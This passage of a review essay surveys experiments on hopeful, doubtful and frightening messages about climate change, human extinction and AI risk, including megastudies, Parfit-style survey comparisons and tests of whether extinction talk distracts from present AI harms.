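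Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues (2019), in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, made a similar distinction for doubt. In an April 2013 national survey, they first asked 674 Americans who believed in global warming what made them hopeful or doubtful that people could reduce it. Among those who answered the question about hope, the most common replies were that they were not hopeful (17%), that people were making an effort (16%) and that awareness was rising (15%). Only 10% mentioned science or technology. The main reason for doubt was that most people treat the problem as a low priority.

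They turned these answers into statements and asked a second sample, of 1,310 people, how much they agreed with each. The answers fell into four groups. The last column of the table shows how each belief correlated with support for climate policies and with willingness to take political action, such as signing a petition. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Belief | Meaning | Example | Correlation with support and action |
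|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | People can solve the problem and will | "Humanity will rise to the occasion" | About 0.2 |
| False hope | Something other than human effort will solve it | "Nature will take care of it" | −0.30 to −0.44 |
| Constructive doubt | People could solve it but may not do enough | "Most people are unwilling to take individual action" | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| Fatalistic doubt | Nothing people do can solve it | "It's already too late to do anything" | −0.30 to −0.44 |

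People who held false hope also tended to hold fatalistic doubt (a correlation of 0.64), even though the two sound like opposites. This makes sense, because someone who believes that nature controls the climate can conclude either that it will be fine or that we are doomed, and either way has no reason to write to a politician.

Marlon and colleagues also found that people with constructive hope were more willing to take political action, and that this relationship was stronger among those with constructive doubt, who doubted that others were doing enough. They did not find this pattern for policy support.

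The positive correlations are small. A correlation of 0.2 means that constructive hope accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's willingness to act. The negative correlations are larger but less surprising, since agreeing that "we don't need to worry" is close to saying that no new policy is needed.

The surveys also cannot show whether hope or action came first. Researchers who interviewed people at a large climate march in New York in 2014 met some who had felt no hope until they arrived and saw the crowd. Others said they were still not hopeful and were marching out of duty. Brittany Bloodhart, a co-author of the study, later said in Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) that the serious activists she knows "have a little bit of hope" but are mostly pessimistic. She stressed that this was only a personal observation.

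### A doom-and-gloom message in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of a frightening climate message. The study compared 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. This design, called a megastudy or an intervention tournament, tests every message in one experiment on the same outcomes, so a message cannot look better just because its inventor chose an easier question or a friendlier audience.

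One group read a "doom and gloom" text with pictures, which said that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had expected, and that anyone worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, such as carbon taxes and better public transport. They also said whether they would share a tip on social media about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they did a task that took effort, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit from pages of 60 numbers. For each page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree. Participants could stop at any time, and about half finished all eight pages.

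The doom-and-gloom text increased willingness to share the tip by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten messages. It did so even among people who did not believe in climate change. But it appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted, and it lowered support for climate policies among people with low or moderate belief in climate change, though not among firm believers.

The four messages that reduced planting also took the longest to complete, so people may have planted fewer trees because they had spent several minutes on the questionnaire and wanted to finish. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, and five of the other messages, not including the doom-and-gloom text, seemed to increase planting. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that gloom discourages effort, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence for its effect on sharing.

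People who were willing to share the tip also tended to plant more trees, whichever message they had seen, so there is little evidence that people shared it instead of doing something useful.

One group read hopeful stories about collective action that had worked, including the international effort to restore the ozone layer and protests that led American governors to build a network for charging electric cars. These stories increased support for climate policy, but in the effort test they did not lead people to plant more trees than the control group. Before the results were adjusted for time, no other message did either.

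In a linked study, behavioural scientists and members of the public tried to predict the American results. The scientists predicted the effects on beliefs and policy support more accurately than the public did. For tree planting, neither group's predictions were more accurate than simply assuming that no message would have an effect. Ord may have judged his readers well, but even specialists could not predict which messages would get people to act.

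### New trials in 2025 and 2026

Three more large trials appeared over the next two years, all in the United States. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel et al. (2026) first repeated experiments on three highly cited strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that any of them persuaded people. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten changed several attitudes by one to four percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes.

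Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, looking mainly at effects on collective action. The most consistently effective message was hopeful. It described the Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists, and credited it with helping to pass the Inflation Reduction Act, a major climate law. It also told readers that taking action could make them happier and help them form "deep connections with others", and asked them to write about such experiences.

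Readers of this message scored ten percentage points higher on public advocacy, which included joining a mailing list and promising to march, than a control group that watched a video about tying knots (d = 0.30). They scored six points higher on political advocacy, such as signing petitions (d = 0.16). The larger effect is about as large as the average effect of fear appeals in health research, though it comes from the best of 17 messages.

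In follow-up studies, Goldwert and colleagues found that telling people both that they could succeed and that they would enjoy it worked better than telling them either alone. A message that combined frightening facts with solutions was less effective. This result is relevant to Witte's model, which recommends pairing fear with a remedy. But the two messages differed in many other ways, including the frightening one's emphasis on injustice, so the result doesn't show that removing the fear would have made that message more effective.

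Americans responded to evidence that people like them could win, but not to a message about the benefits of climate action, including cleaner air, better health and more jobs. The benefits message did no better than the knot-tying video on any outcome. Ord's scenes of a flourishing future also describe what people stand to gain.

The hopeful message stood out less when people had to do more than make a promise. Presenting climate action as patriotic was the most effective way to get people to write to a politician. Donations rose most, by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, after a message about loss, which warned that pollution was spoiling America's pure and sacred landscapes. Goldwert and colleagues contacted all the participants again two weeks later and detected no lasting effect from any message, but only a quarter replied, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

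Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 exercises on 7,624 Americans who already believed in climate change. They asked participants whether they intended to do more about it, for example by eating less meat, donating or volunteering, but did not observe participants' behavior.

Their results complicate the case for efficacy. Participants who learned how much different actions would reduce emissions came to believe that those actions would do more good, but did not become more willing to take them. The Sunrise message may have done better because it told a story about a group that had got something done, rather than giving a statistic.

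All three trials that compared several exercises included one in which people wrote a letter to a child, to be read decades later, about what they were doing to leave a habitable planet. The exercise's results depended heavily on which outcome the researchers chose to measure.

| Trial | Participants | Effects of writing the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | 63 countries | Largest increase in policy support (2.6 points out of 100), but apparently fewer trees planted |
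| Sinclair and colleagues | Americans who believed in climate change | Second-largest increase in intentions to act, and more willingness to share petitions |
| Goldwert and colleagues | Americans in general | More financial advocacy and promises to change lifestyle, but no more political advocacy |

The letter is hard to classify as hopeful or frightening. In Sinclair and colleagues' trial, it made people feel more hopeful and determined, but also angrier. It may be closest in spirit to Ord's appeal to future generations, except that the writer knows the child.

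### Imagining success and imagining the obstacle

Sinclair and colleagues also had some people picture themselves living in a future that climate action had improved, and others picture themselves suffering in a future that action could have prevented. Picturing the bad future increased intentions to act more than anything else in the trial, and it made people angrier and more afraid. Picturing the good future was not among the six exercises that worked.

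The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has spent decades studying why pleasant visions of the future may fail to motivate people. She distinguishes expecting to succeed from daydreaming about success. In a study published in 1991, she and Thomas Wadden followed 25 women through a weight-loss programme. Women who expected to succeed lost more weight, but those with the most positive daydreams about being slim lost less. The study was very small and could not prove that the daydreams caused the difference. In later experiments, however, people asked to daydream about success felt less energetic afterwards. Oettingen argues that enjoying imagined success gives people some of the satisfaction of achieving it, so they relax.

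Her remedy is mental contrasting, which pairs the good future with whatever stands in its way. Someone who wants to stop driving to work might do it like this:

1. They choose a wish they think they can fulfil, such as cycling to work twice a week.
2. They imagine the best result, perhaps arriving awake and cheerful after a ride along the river.
3. They imagine the main obstacle, which is that they get up too late.
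4. In a longer version of the exercise, they also make a plan for the obstacle: if it is ten o'clock on a Sunday night, they will lay out their cycling clothes and set the alarm.

The third step turns the daydream into a problem to solve. In Oettingen's experiments, contrasting made people more committed if they thought they had a good chance of success and less committed if they thought their chances were poor. People who think about the obstacle before the good future do not get the same benefit, apparently because they don't see the obstacle as standing between them and that future.

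Sinclair and colleagues adapted two planning exercises from this method. Participants chose an action, such as taking a train instead of flying or volunteering for a campaign, and then imagined the steps, the obstacles and the outcome. Both exercises increased their intentions to act. This fits Oettingen's theory, but the exercises also gave people a specific plan, which could have helped on its own. Imagining a good future did not raise intentions in this trial, which also fits her theory. The stronger part of her theory predicts that it would lower them, but nothing in the results suggests that it did.

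*The Precipice* resembles mental contrasting on a grand scale. Ord describes a magnificent future and then the dangers that could prevent it, which is the order Oettingen recommends. Nobody has tested whether the book raises readers' effort, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. In Oettingen's exercise, the wish and the obstacle both belong to the person doing it, who can act on the obstacle by, for example, setting an alarm clock. Ord's obstacles include an arms race and a badly funded weapons convention, and most readers can do little about either.

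The condition that people expect to succeed is also harder to meet than it looks. Ord's odds may lead a reader to expect humanity to succeed, but the theory concerns people's confidence in what they are about to attempt themselves. Ord also returns to the vast future in his last chapter, so some readers may finish the book daydreaming about it.

The survey by Marlon and colleagues gives a somewhat better reason to expect the pairing to work. Ord says that humanity can control the greatest risks but is doing far too little now, which combines constructive hope with constructive doubt. A reader who remembers only that the dangerous period will end in a few centuries could still form a false hope, because they may expect it to end by itself.

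The same theory suggests that doom messaging could discourage effort, though this too is an inference. If people who expect to fail give up after thinking hard about an obstacle, then describing a wonderful future with AI and adding that we will almost certainly never reach it could produce less effort than any other message.

### From climate change to extinction

The difference between the effects on sharing and on effort is the finding most likely to apply to existential risk. Frightening news about a pathogen or an AI system is as easy to share as frightening news about the climate, so a campaign could reach millions of people without gaining many volunteers. The risk of complacency probably applies too. It may even be greater, because a person who hears that experts are making progress on AI safety has no easy way to check.

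People can see at least some of the danger of climate change for themselves, since they have lived through hotter summers. Scientists also measure emissions and publish a new figure every year, so Hornsey and Fielding could tell participants that emissions had stopped growing. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of human extinction. The closest equivalent to that news would be a lower estimate from someone like Ord, which readers would have to take on trust.

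The remedies for climate change are also much better known. Experimenters who wanted to offer people something useful to do could choose from a long list of actions and say roughly how much carbon each would save. Partial success counts as well, since two degrees of warming is better than three. Someone who helps to lower the risk of an engineered pandemic may never learn whether it made any difference, because the pandemic might not have happened anyway.

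Existing beliefs may matter even more. Participants in the 63 countries gave statements about the reality and danger of climate change an average rating of about 86 out of 100. Many people have never thought seriously about extinction from AI or a designed virus, and some find the idea ridiculous. In the climate experiment, the doom-and-gloom text reduced policy support among people who were not already convinced. If the same happens with messages about extinction, the people a campaign most needs to persuade are the most likely to react badly. But people new to a danger may learn more from a warning than people who have heard it for 30 years, so the effect could go the other way.

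The exercise that worked best in Sinclair and colleagues' trial asked people to imagine themselves living in a damaged world. It would be difficult to adapt to messages about human extinction. People can picture their own street in a heatwave, with the power out and an elderly neighbour who needs help, but they can't picture their own life after extinction. They could imagine the last weeks before it, but that would be far more frightening than anything in these trials and would leave them with no future self to protect.

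## How people judge extinction when shown a good future

Ord assumes that readers will care more about extinction once they see what humanity would lose. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) ran the closest test of that assumption in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They surveyed about 2,500 people in samples of the British public, the American public and Oxford students.

### Parfit's three outcomes

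Their design comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In a blog post with the same title, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert explains that Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the last was the worst, but he wanted to know which step brings the greater loss. He believed that far more is lost in going from 99% to 100% than from peace to 99%, because only extinction ends the future. He predicted that most people would disagree.

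Two people could both rate the badness of extinction seven out of seven, one because of the deaths alone and the other mainly because of the lost future. A researcher can tell them apart by asking them to compare extinction with a catastrophe that kills 80% of eight billion people. The catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion, and extinction would kill the remaining 1.6 billion as well. The person who cares only about deaths will say that the first 6.4 billion make the bigger difference, while the person who cares about the future will say that the last 1.6 billion do, because nobody would be left to rebuild.

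The two would also spend money differently. A shelter that could keep 10,000 people alive through any disaster would save almost nobody by the first person's count, but it might save nearly everything by the second's.

Schubert and colleagues asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. They also replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because people like the word peace, and did not say what the catastrophe was. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. These participants then said which was greater, the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the difference between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

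Each participant saw one of five versions:

- Plain: the three outcomes and nothing else.
- Zebras: the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- Sterilisation: the catastrophe kills nobody, but leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.
- Reminder: a note asks people to consider the long-term consequences, and points out that humanity could recover from losing 80% but not from losing everyone.
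- Very good future: if humanity survives, it lives for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or sadness.

The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking. The students saw only two versions.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
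| Zebras | 44% | 35% | |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about most people. The zebras and the sterilisation help to explain why. When people read about billions of human deaths, they think about the victims, and by that measure losing 80% is nearly as bad as losing everyone. With fewer human victims to think about, more people noticed that a species would end. (The American result for sterilisation was close enough to the plain version that it could be due to chance.)

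### What the good future added

In both countries, the reminder alone produced roughly half of the total change, so a speaker could get much of the effect by saying that humanity can rebuild after a catastrophe only if some people survive. This is easier to defend than a promise of paradise, and it avoids most of the objections to arguing from a utopian future.

Describing a wonderful future persuaded many more people, which supports Ord's decision to spend a chapter on humanity's potential. But the description also said that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, whereas the reminder said only that it could. The description added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some participants may have been reacting to that loss rather than to the loss of a wonderful future.

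The participants also had to take the perfect future as given, whereas Ord's readers can doubt the deliberately more modest future he describes. Schubert and colleagues did not test a future that was much better than today but not perfect, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain with a more believable message.

Schubert writes in the blog post that views on extinction may be "relatively unstable", partly because most people have not thought much about it. If a short paragraph can change so many answers, a speaker has a good chance of changing them too, though a later speaker has a good chance of changing them again.

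### From judgement to priorities

Schubert and colleagues gave the same task to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even in the plain version. The researchers suggest this judgement may be a key motive for taking up the work. But they recruited participants through effective altruism's newsletter and similar online groups, where members often discuss this question. Some participants probably joined first and came to this judgement later.

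The other participants only gave opinions and were not asked to donate or to choose between preventing extinction and helping a cause closer to home. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, came closer to testing such a choice in five surveys and experiments in the United States and China. About two-thirds of people in both countries said that extinction within a century would be bad. In one American survey, 63% agreed that preventing it should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes.

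People ranked extinction low even though they thought it possible. In the United States, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but people said it would have to be about 30% before extinction deserved to come first. In China, the estimate was 15% and the threshold about 40%. Ord's estimate of one in six, about 17%, is below both thresholds.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Thinking about the city made the stakes of extinction look larger, and the median chance that people required fell from 20% to 9.5%. But it hardly changed how they divided limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as schools and hospitals. In another experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability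 of a disaster by the harm it would do. The lesson did not change their priorities either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people who had no lesson.

The two experiments show that a person can accept that extinction is worse than they had thought and still want to spend the money on a hospital. They also suggest Ord was wise to avoid arguments that rely on multiplication. But neither experiment described a good future, so they don't show that his approach would fail.

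### Whether people expect the future to be good

Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans how good the future would be if humanity survived. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51), which fits Ord's argument that optimism makes the danger urgent. On average, though, participants expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

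Other surveys also find pessimism about the future. In Pew Research Center's *On the Country's 250th Anniversary* (2026), 48% of Americans were optimistic about their country's future and 51% were pessimistic. Two-thirds thought the country would be more politically divided by 2050. Yet in a survey the year before, 68% said they felt hopeful when they thought about the future, so a person can feel hopeful without expecting much to improve. Farsight, a magazine from the Danish futures institute CIFS, reports that only 24% of Danes think their descendants will have better lives than they do, while 32% expect worse ones.

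Pollsters rarely ask about the timescales that interest Ord. *Australians are pessimistic about longterm future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a poll that asked 1,050 people about life up to 10,000 years ahead. 20% thought life would be better for humanity in 10,000 years, 35% thought it would be worse, and 45% were unsure. A speaker who tells this audience that extinction would deprive us of a magnificent future has to persuade most of them that such a future is likely, though those who were unsure may be willing to listen.

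Ord may be right to describe past progress first. In the Archbridge Institute's *Progress Pulse 4*, a 2025 survey of 2,086 American adults, 73% of those who thought life had improved over the past 50 years expected it to improve over the next 50, compared with 33% of everyone else. But some people may simply be optimistic about both the past and the future, in which case teaching pessimists about past progress would not make them expect a better world.

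### Concern for people not yet born

Ord's reason from the future also requires readers to care about later generations, and in general terms most people do. In *Responsibility to future generations*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) analysed 2009–2011 surveys of 109,513 people in 34 European countries. A majority in every country except Latvia (48%) agreed that society should make reforms to benefit future generations, even at some sacrifice now. Political ideology made almost no difference.

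That concern weakens when people weigh future generations against people closer to them in time. *Moral Future-Thinking* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a bias towards the present across five studies of the moral standing people give to future generations. *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025) cites estimates that only 3% to 20% of Americans care equally about all future generations, however distant.

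Law, Young and Syropoulos tried to increase concern for future generations in three studies with 8,775 people. One exercise, adapted from a book by MacAskill, asked participants to imagine dropping a glass bottle on a forest path and having to pick up the pieces because a child was coming. They then read that it would make no difference whether the child cut herself next week or in a century. In another exercise, participants imagined leading a government committee for future generations and wrote a speech. Both exercises made people more concerned about future generations, though the effects were small (d between 0.16 and 0.25). The bottle exercise also worked in a follow-up in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and Britain.

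In one study, participants divided up 100 points of moral concern. People who had done neither exercise gave an average of 66 points to family, friends and acquaintances, compared with 61 among those who had imagined the committee and 63 among those who had imagined the bottle. The points given to strangers and people in need did not fall significantly. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that concern for the far future will come at the expense of the poor, though allocating points is different from donating money.

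These effects may be smaller than they look. Both exercises told participants that future people matter, while the comparison group read nothing, so some people may just have repeated what they had been told. The committee exercise also seems to have made some people drop out. About 27% of those who finished the first two studies had done it, but random assignment should have produced a third. The people who stayed may have been the most willing to think about future generations.

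### Wanting to be remembered

Asking people what later generations will think of them is a more self-interested way to make them care about those generations. Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, asked some of their 312 American participants to write a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for, while the rest wrote nothing. Everyone then decided how much of a possible $10 lottery prize they would give to a tree-planting charity. The essay writers offered $3.34 on average and the others $2.31 (d = 0.34).

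Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results. Wickersham, Zaval and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of place and legacy framing on climate action*, found that a similar essay increased donations among young, middle-aged and older adults, compared with writing about how to make scrambled eggs. But their instructions mentioned having a positive impact on the environment, which may have hinted at the charity. Syropoulos and colleagues used the 2015 essay in a larger experiment with 3,175 people and five exercises. The essay increased donations by only 26 cents, which could easily be chance, and their estimate rules out an effect as large as the original. Only a letter to someone who would be 28 in 2050 clearly increased donations, by 49 cents. An extract from MacAskill's book made people feel more responsible for future generations but did not clearly increase their donations.

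Wanting to leave a legacy supports Ord's reason about the future, but it may motivate people less for extinction than for trees. In follow-up experiments, Zaval and colleagues found that thoughts of legacy seemed to change behaviour only when people felt they had some control over the outcome. Coleman and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much different groups could do to reduce the risk of extinction. People gave governments 5.8 and ordinary citizens 3.0.

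*The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation*, a study of environmental decisions, distinguishes the wish to have a lasting impact from the wish to be remembered well. The difference matters more for extinction, because someone who helps prevent a pandemic may get no thanks for it, and if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to blame those who did nothing. Appealing to impact therefore seems safer than appealing to reputation.

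### Repaying the dead

Ord's argument from the past appeals to a debt to earlier generations. Hanne Watkins and Geoffrey Goodwin tested a similar idea in *Reflecting on Sacrifices Made by Past Generations Increases a Sense of Obligation*. In their first study, according to BPS Research Digest's *Thinking about past generations could help us tackle climate change* (2019), they asked 200 people to write about either their ancestors' sacrifices or their own taste in clothes. Those who wrote about sacrifices felt more grateful to past generations and more obliged to future ones, but they did not rate environmental issues as more important.

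In a second study, thinking about sacrifices did not make people significantly more willing to pay for environmental protection. In a third, people who read about sacrifices in the Second World War felt more grateful, but also thought their own generation was less worthy. Their sense of obligation did not clearly increase. When Syropoulos and colleagues repeated the first exercise in their larger experiment, it again increased people's sense of responsibility (d = 0.22), but not their donations.

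So Ord's appeal to the past probably makes readers feel a duty. He may also be appealing to something they already believe. In Coleman and colleagues' survey, the reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died, which are close to Ord's reasons from the past, the future and the present.

### Reasons still without a test

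Responses to the plain version of Parfit's comparison suggest that people think of present victims without prompting. Thinking of them gives people a reason to fear extinction, but almost as much reason to fear a disaster that humanity could survive. None of these experiments tested whether a message about present deaths or one about the future leads people to do more about extinction.

They also leave out Ord's appeals to virtue and to the chance that Earth holds the only intelligent life in the universe. Researchers could easily test the appeal to Earth's uniqueness by giving everyone Parfit's three outcomes, telling half of them that the galaxy is full of other civilisations and the rest that it is empty, and seeing whether more people in the second group found extinction uniquely bad. To learn whether the idea also moves people to act, researchers would have to let participants donate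 to work on preventing extinction. The donation experiments on legacy and ancestors all used a tree-planting charity.

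## Experiments with fearful and hopeful messages about AI

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on messages about AI than on messages about health or the climate. The only direct comparison found so far between fearful and hopeful articles about an AI catastrophe comes from Johanna's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, the results of which she posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. She ran the study before 2025, so opinions may have changed since.

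### A fearful article and a hopeful one

Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article about AI, and the fourth was a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused them or if they got out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, while the hope article highlighted promising efforts to reduce them. The mixed article began with fear and moved on to hope.

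People who read the fear article rated the existential risk from AI highest, followed by those who read the mixed article and then those who read the hope article. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of people who read the fear article chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The fear article also reduced the share who chose 1 to a third of the control group's share.

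Fear also did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. People who felt afraid were more likely to support the pause. People who felt hopeful were less likely to, which makes sense because someone who has just read that safety work is going well has less reason to want a drastic remedy. Women and older people were also more supportive.

The results were different when Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support compared with the control group. The hope article produced the highest average, but the three articles did not differ significantly. With about 300 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.23 or more, which is nearly as large as the average effect of fear appeals in health research. The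 study could easily have missed a smaller advantage for either hope or fear.

Johanna attributes the higher average at least partly to readers finding the hope article more credible and being more confident that regulation would work. Feeling hopeful did not itself seem to increase support for regulation, and people who felt more afraid were more likely to support it. The fear article frightened people, which increased both their perception of risk and their support for rules, but they trusted it less, and readers who think a journalist is exaggerating may discount the whole warning.

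The importance of confidence in regulation fits Witte's model, in which a frightening message works best when people believe in the remedy. But Johanna could randomly assign the articles, not people's beliefs about regulation. Someone who generally trusts the government may expect regulation to work and also support it, whichever article they read.

She also used only one article for each emotion. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, pointed out that some other difference between the articles could explain the results. For example, if the hopeful article was better written, that alone might have made it more credible. A researcher could reduce this problem by using ten fearful and ten hopeful articles by different writers. Even then, readers of the hopeful articles might be responding to the facts about safety work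 rather than the tone.

People who read either the fear article or the hope article reported being more likely than the control group to look up AI risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. The effects were small, and Johanna did not check whether anyone did so. She advises caution about her findings because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical methods.

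### Good news about the technology

In Johanna's study, the good news was that people were working to reduce the danger. Other experiments have given people good news about AI itself. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) combined pictures with a single sentence about either AI's promise or its dangers, including that it "could spell the end of humanity". The messages made little difference to support for developing AI, which was 59% after the positive sentence, 55% after the negative one and 58% among people who saw neither.

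Longer texts have had larger effects. In an experiment published in the journal Science Communication in 2025, about 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on its benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education, while others read a similar article on its risks in the same areas. On a seven-point scale, the benefits article improved people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points, and the risks article worsened them by 0.80. The risks article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points.

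The benefits article increased support for developing AI but did not reduce support for regulating it. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to describe a good future with AI and also ask for safety rules. But in a separate experiment, good news about AI's environmental effects did reduce support for regulation. Messages about scientific consensus also increased support for AI in two preregistered experiments described in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026).

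Ord's readers could react in the same way. He describes a future without malaria or dementia, and a reader who expects AI to bring it about might conclude that companies should build AI faster. Ord wants people to proceed carefully, so he has to explain why that future is a reason for patience.

Reading the risks article also made people less confident that science solves problems and more inclined to think it creates new ones. They agreed more strongly that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. A campaigner for safety testing would welcome this caution, but the loss of confidence in science could be a problem for Ord, who thinks humanity needs advanced technology to survive in the long run.

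### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

In each experiment, some participants saw five headlines about AI catastrophes, each with a few opening lines. Others saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the sets would differ in topic but not in style.

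The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect on people's views of present harms was inconsistent:

- In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms too, by 0.18 points. The effect was weaker in the third.
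- In the second, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This is what the critics would predict, but the result fell just short of significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.
- In the third, which was the largest, the headlines had no significant effect on how likely or how serious people thought present harms would be.

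Participants also continued to think AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, even after reading about catastrophes. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

These experiments are good evidence about individual readers, but the critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts institutions. A reader can rate both extinction and biased hiring software as serious dangers, while a parliament that spends a week debating one has less time for the other. Testing for this would require studying how legislators, newspapers and funders divide their time and money.

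### A doomsday packet and confidence in testing

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions about it, and found that it made little immediate difference. To check that reading could change opinions at all in a single session, they gave another 100 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. The packet included a warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

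Ninety-seven people passed a reading test, and the researchers compared their answers before and after the packet. They measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of ten in favour of a change means the results are ten times more likely if the packet changed opinions than if it didn't.

After reading the packet, people thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and the evidence for this change was overwhelming (Bayes factor about 147,000). They also became less confident that testing could make AI safe (Bayes factor about 37). The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views changed about humans losing control of AI. This is surprising for a packet about catastrophe, but 97 readers may have been too few to show a modest change. The results favoured no change in people's views on whether AI would replace human workers.

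The fall in confidence could be a problem for campaigns that ask for safety testing. A warning that convinces people that AI is dangerous and that tests won't help raises the perceived threat while lowering response efficacy. Witte's model predicts that such people will try to control their fear instead of the danger. But they might support a stronger remedy, such as a ban. Hou and colleagues did not ask about that, but it would fit Johanna's finding that frightened people were more likely to support a pause.

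The evidence on testing is also weaker than the Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked about AI's effect on society in the same words before and after people read the text, but they asked different questions about testing each time, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions made testing sound harder, people's confidence could have fallen whatever they had read.

In a pilot survey for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people each read one of five short definitions that described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. The two most effective definitions made people less inclined to describe AI as sentient or conscious. Such definitions may also make stories about a machine seizing power harder to believe, but the institute did not test this. Its main experiments, on 7,867 Americans in 2022 and 2023, used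 messages about bias.

*Effective AI Outreach*, a post by a supporter of a mass movement for AI safety, describes a pilot study of 100 people in which short explanations influenced concern about AI and support for regulation. Together with the larger experiments, it suggests that people's opinions about AI are fairly easy to change for a few minutes.

### Choosing the best and worst message

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about the dangers of AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The researchers came from the Seismic Foundation, which works to get the public to act on AI risks; the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank; and Blue State, a communications agency.

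The study used best-worst choice, also called MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to.

Suppose ten people see the four invented messages in this table. Each message's score is the number of people who chose it as best, minus the number who chose it as worst, divided by ten.

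| Message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take your job | 5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| A chatbot could harm your child | 4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| AI could help a terrorist build a virus | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| AI could wipe out humanity | 0 | 5 | −0.5 |

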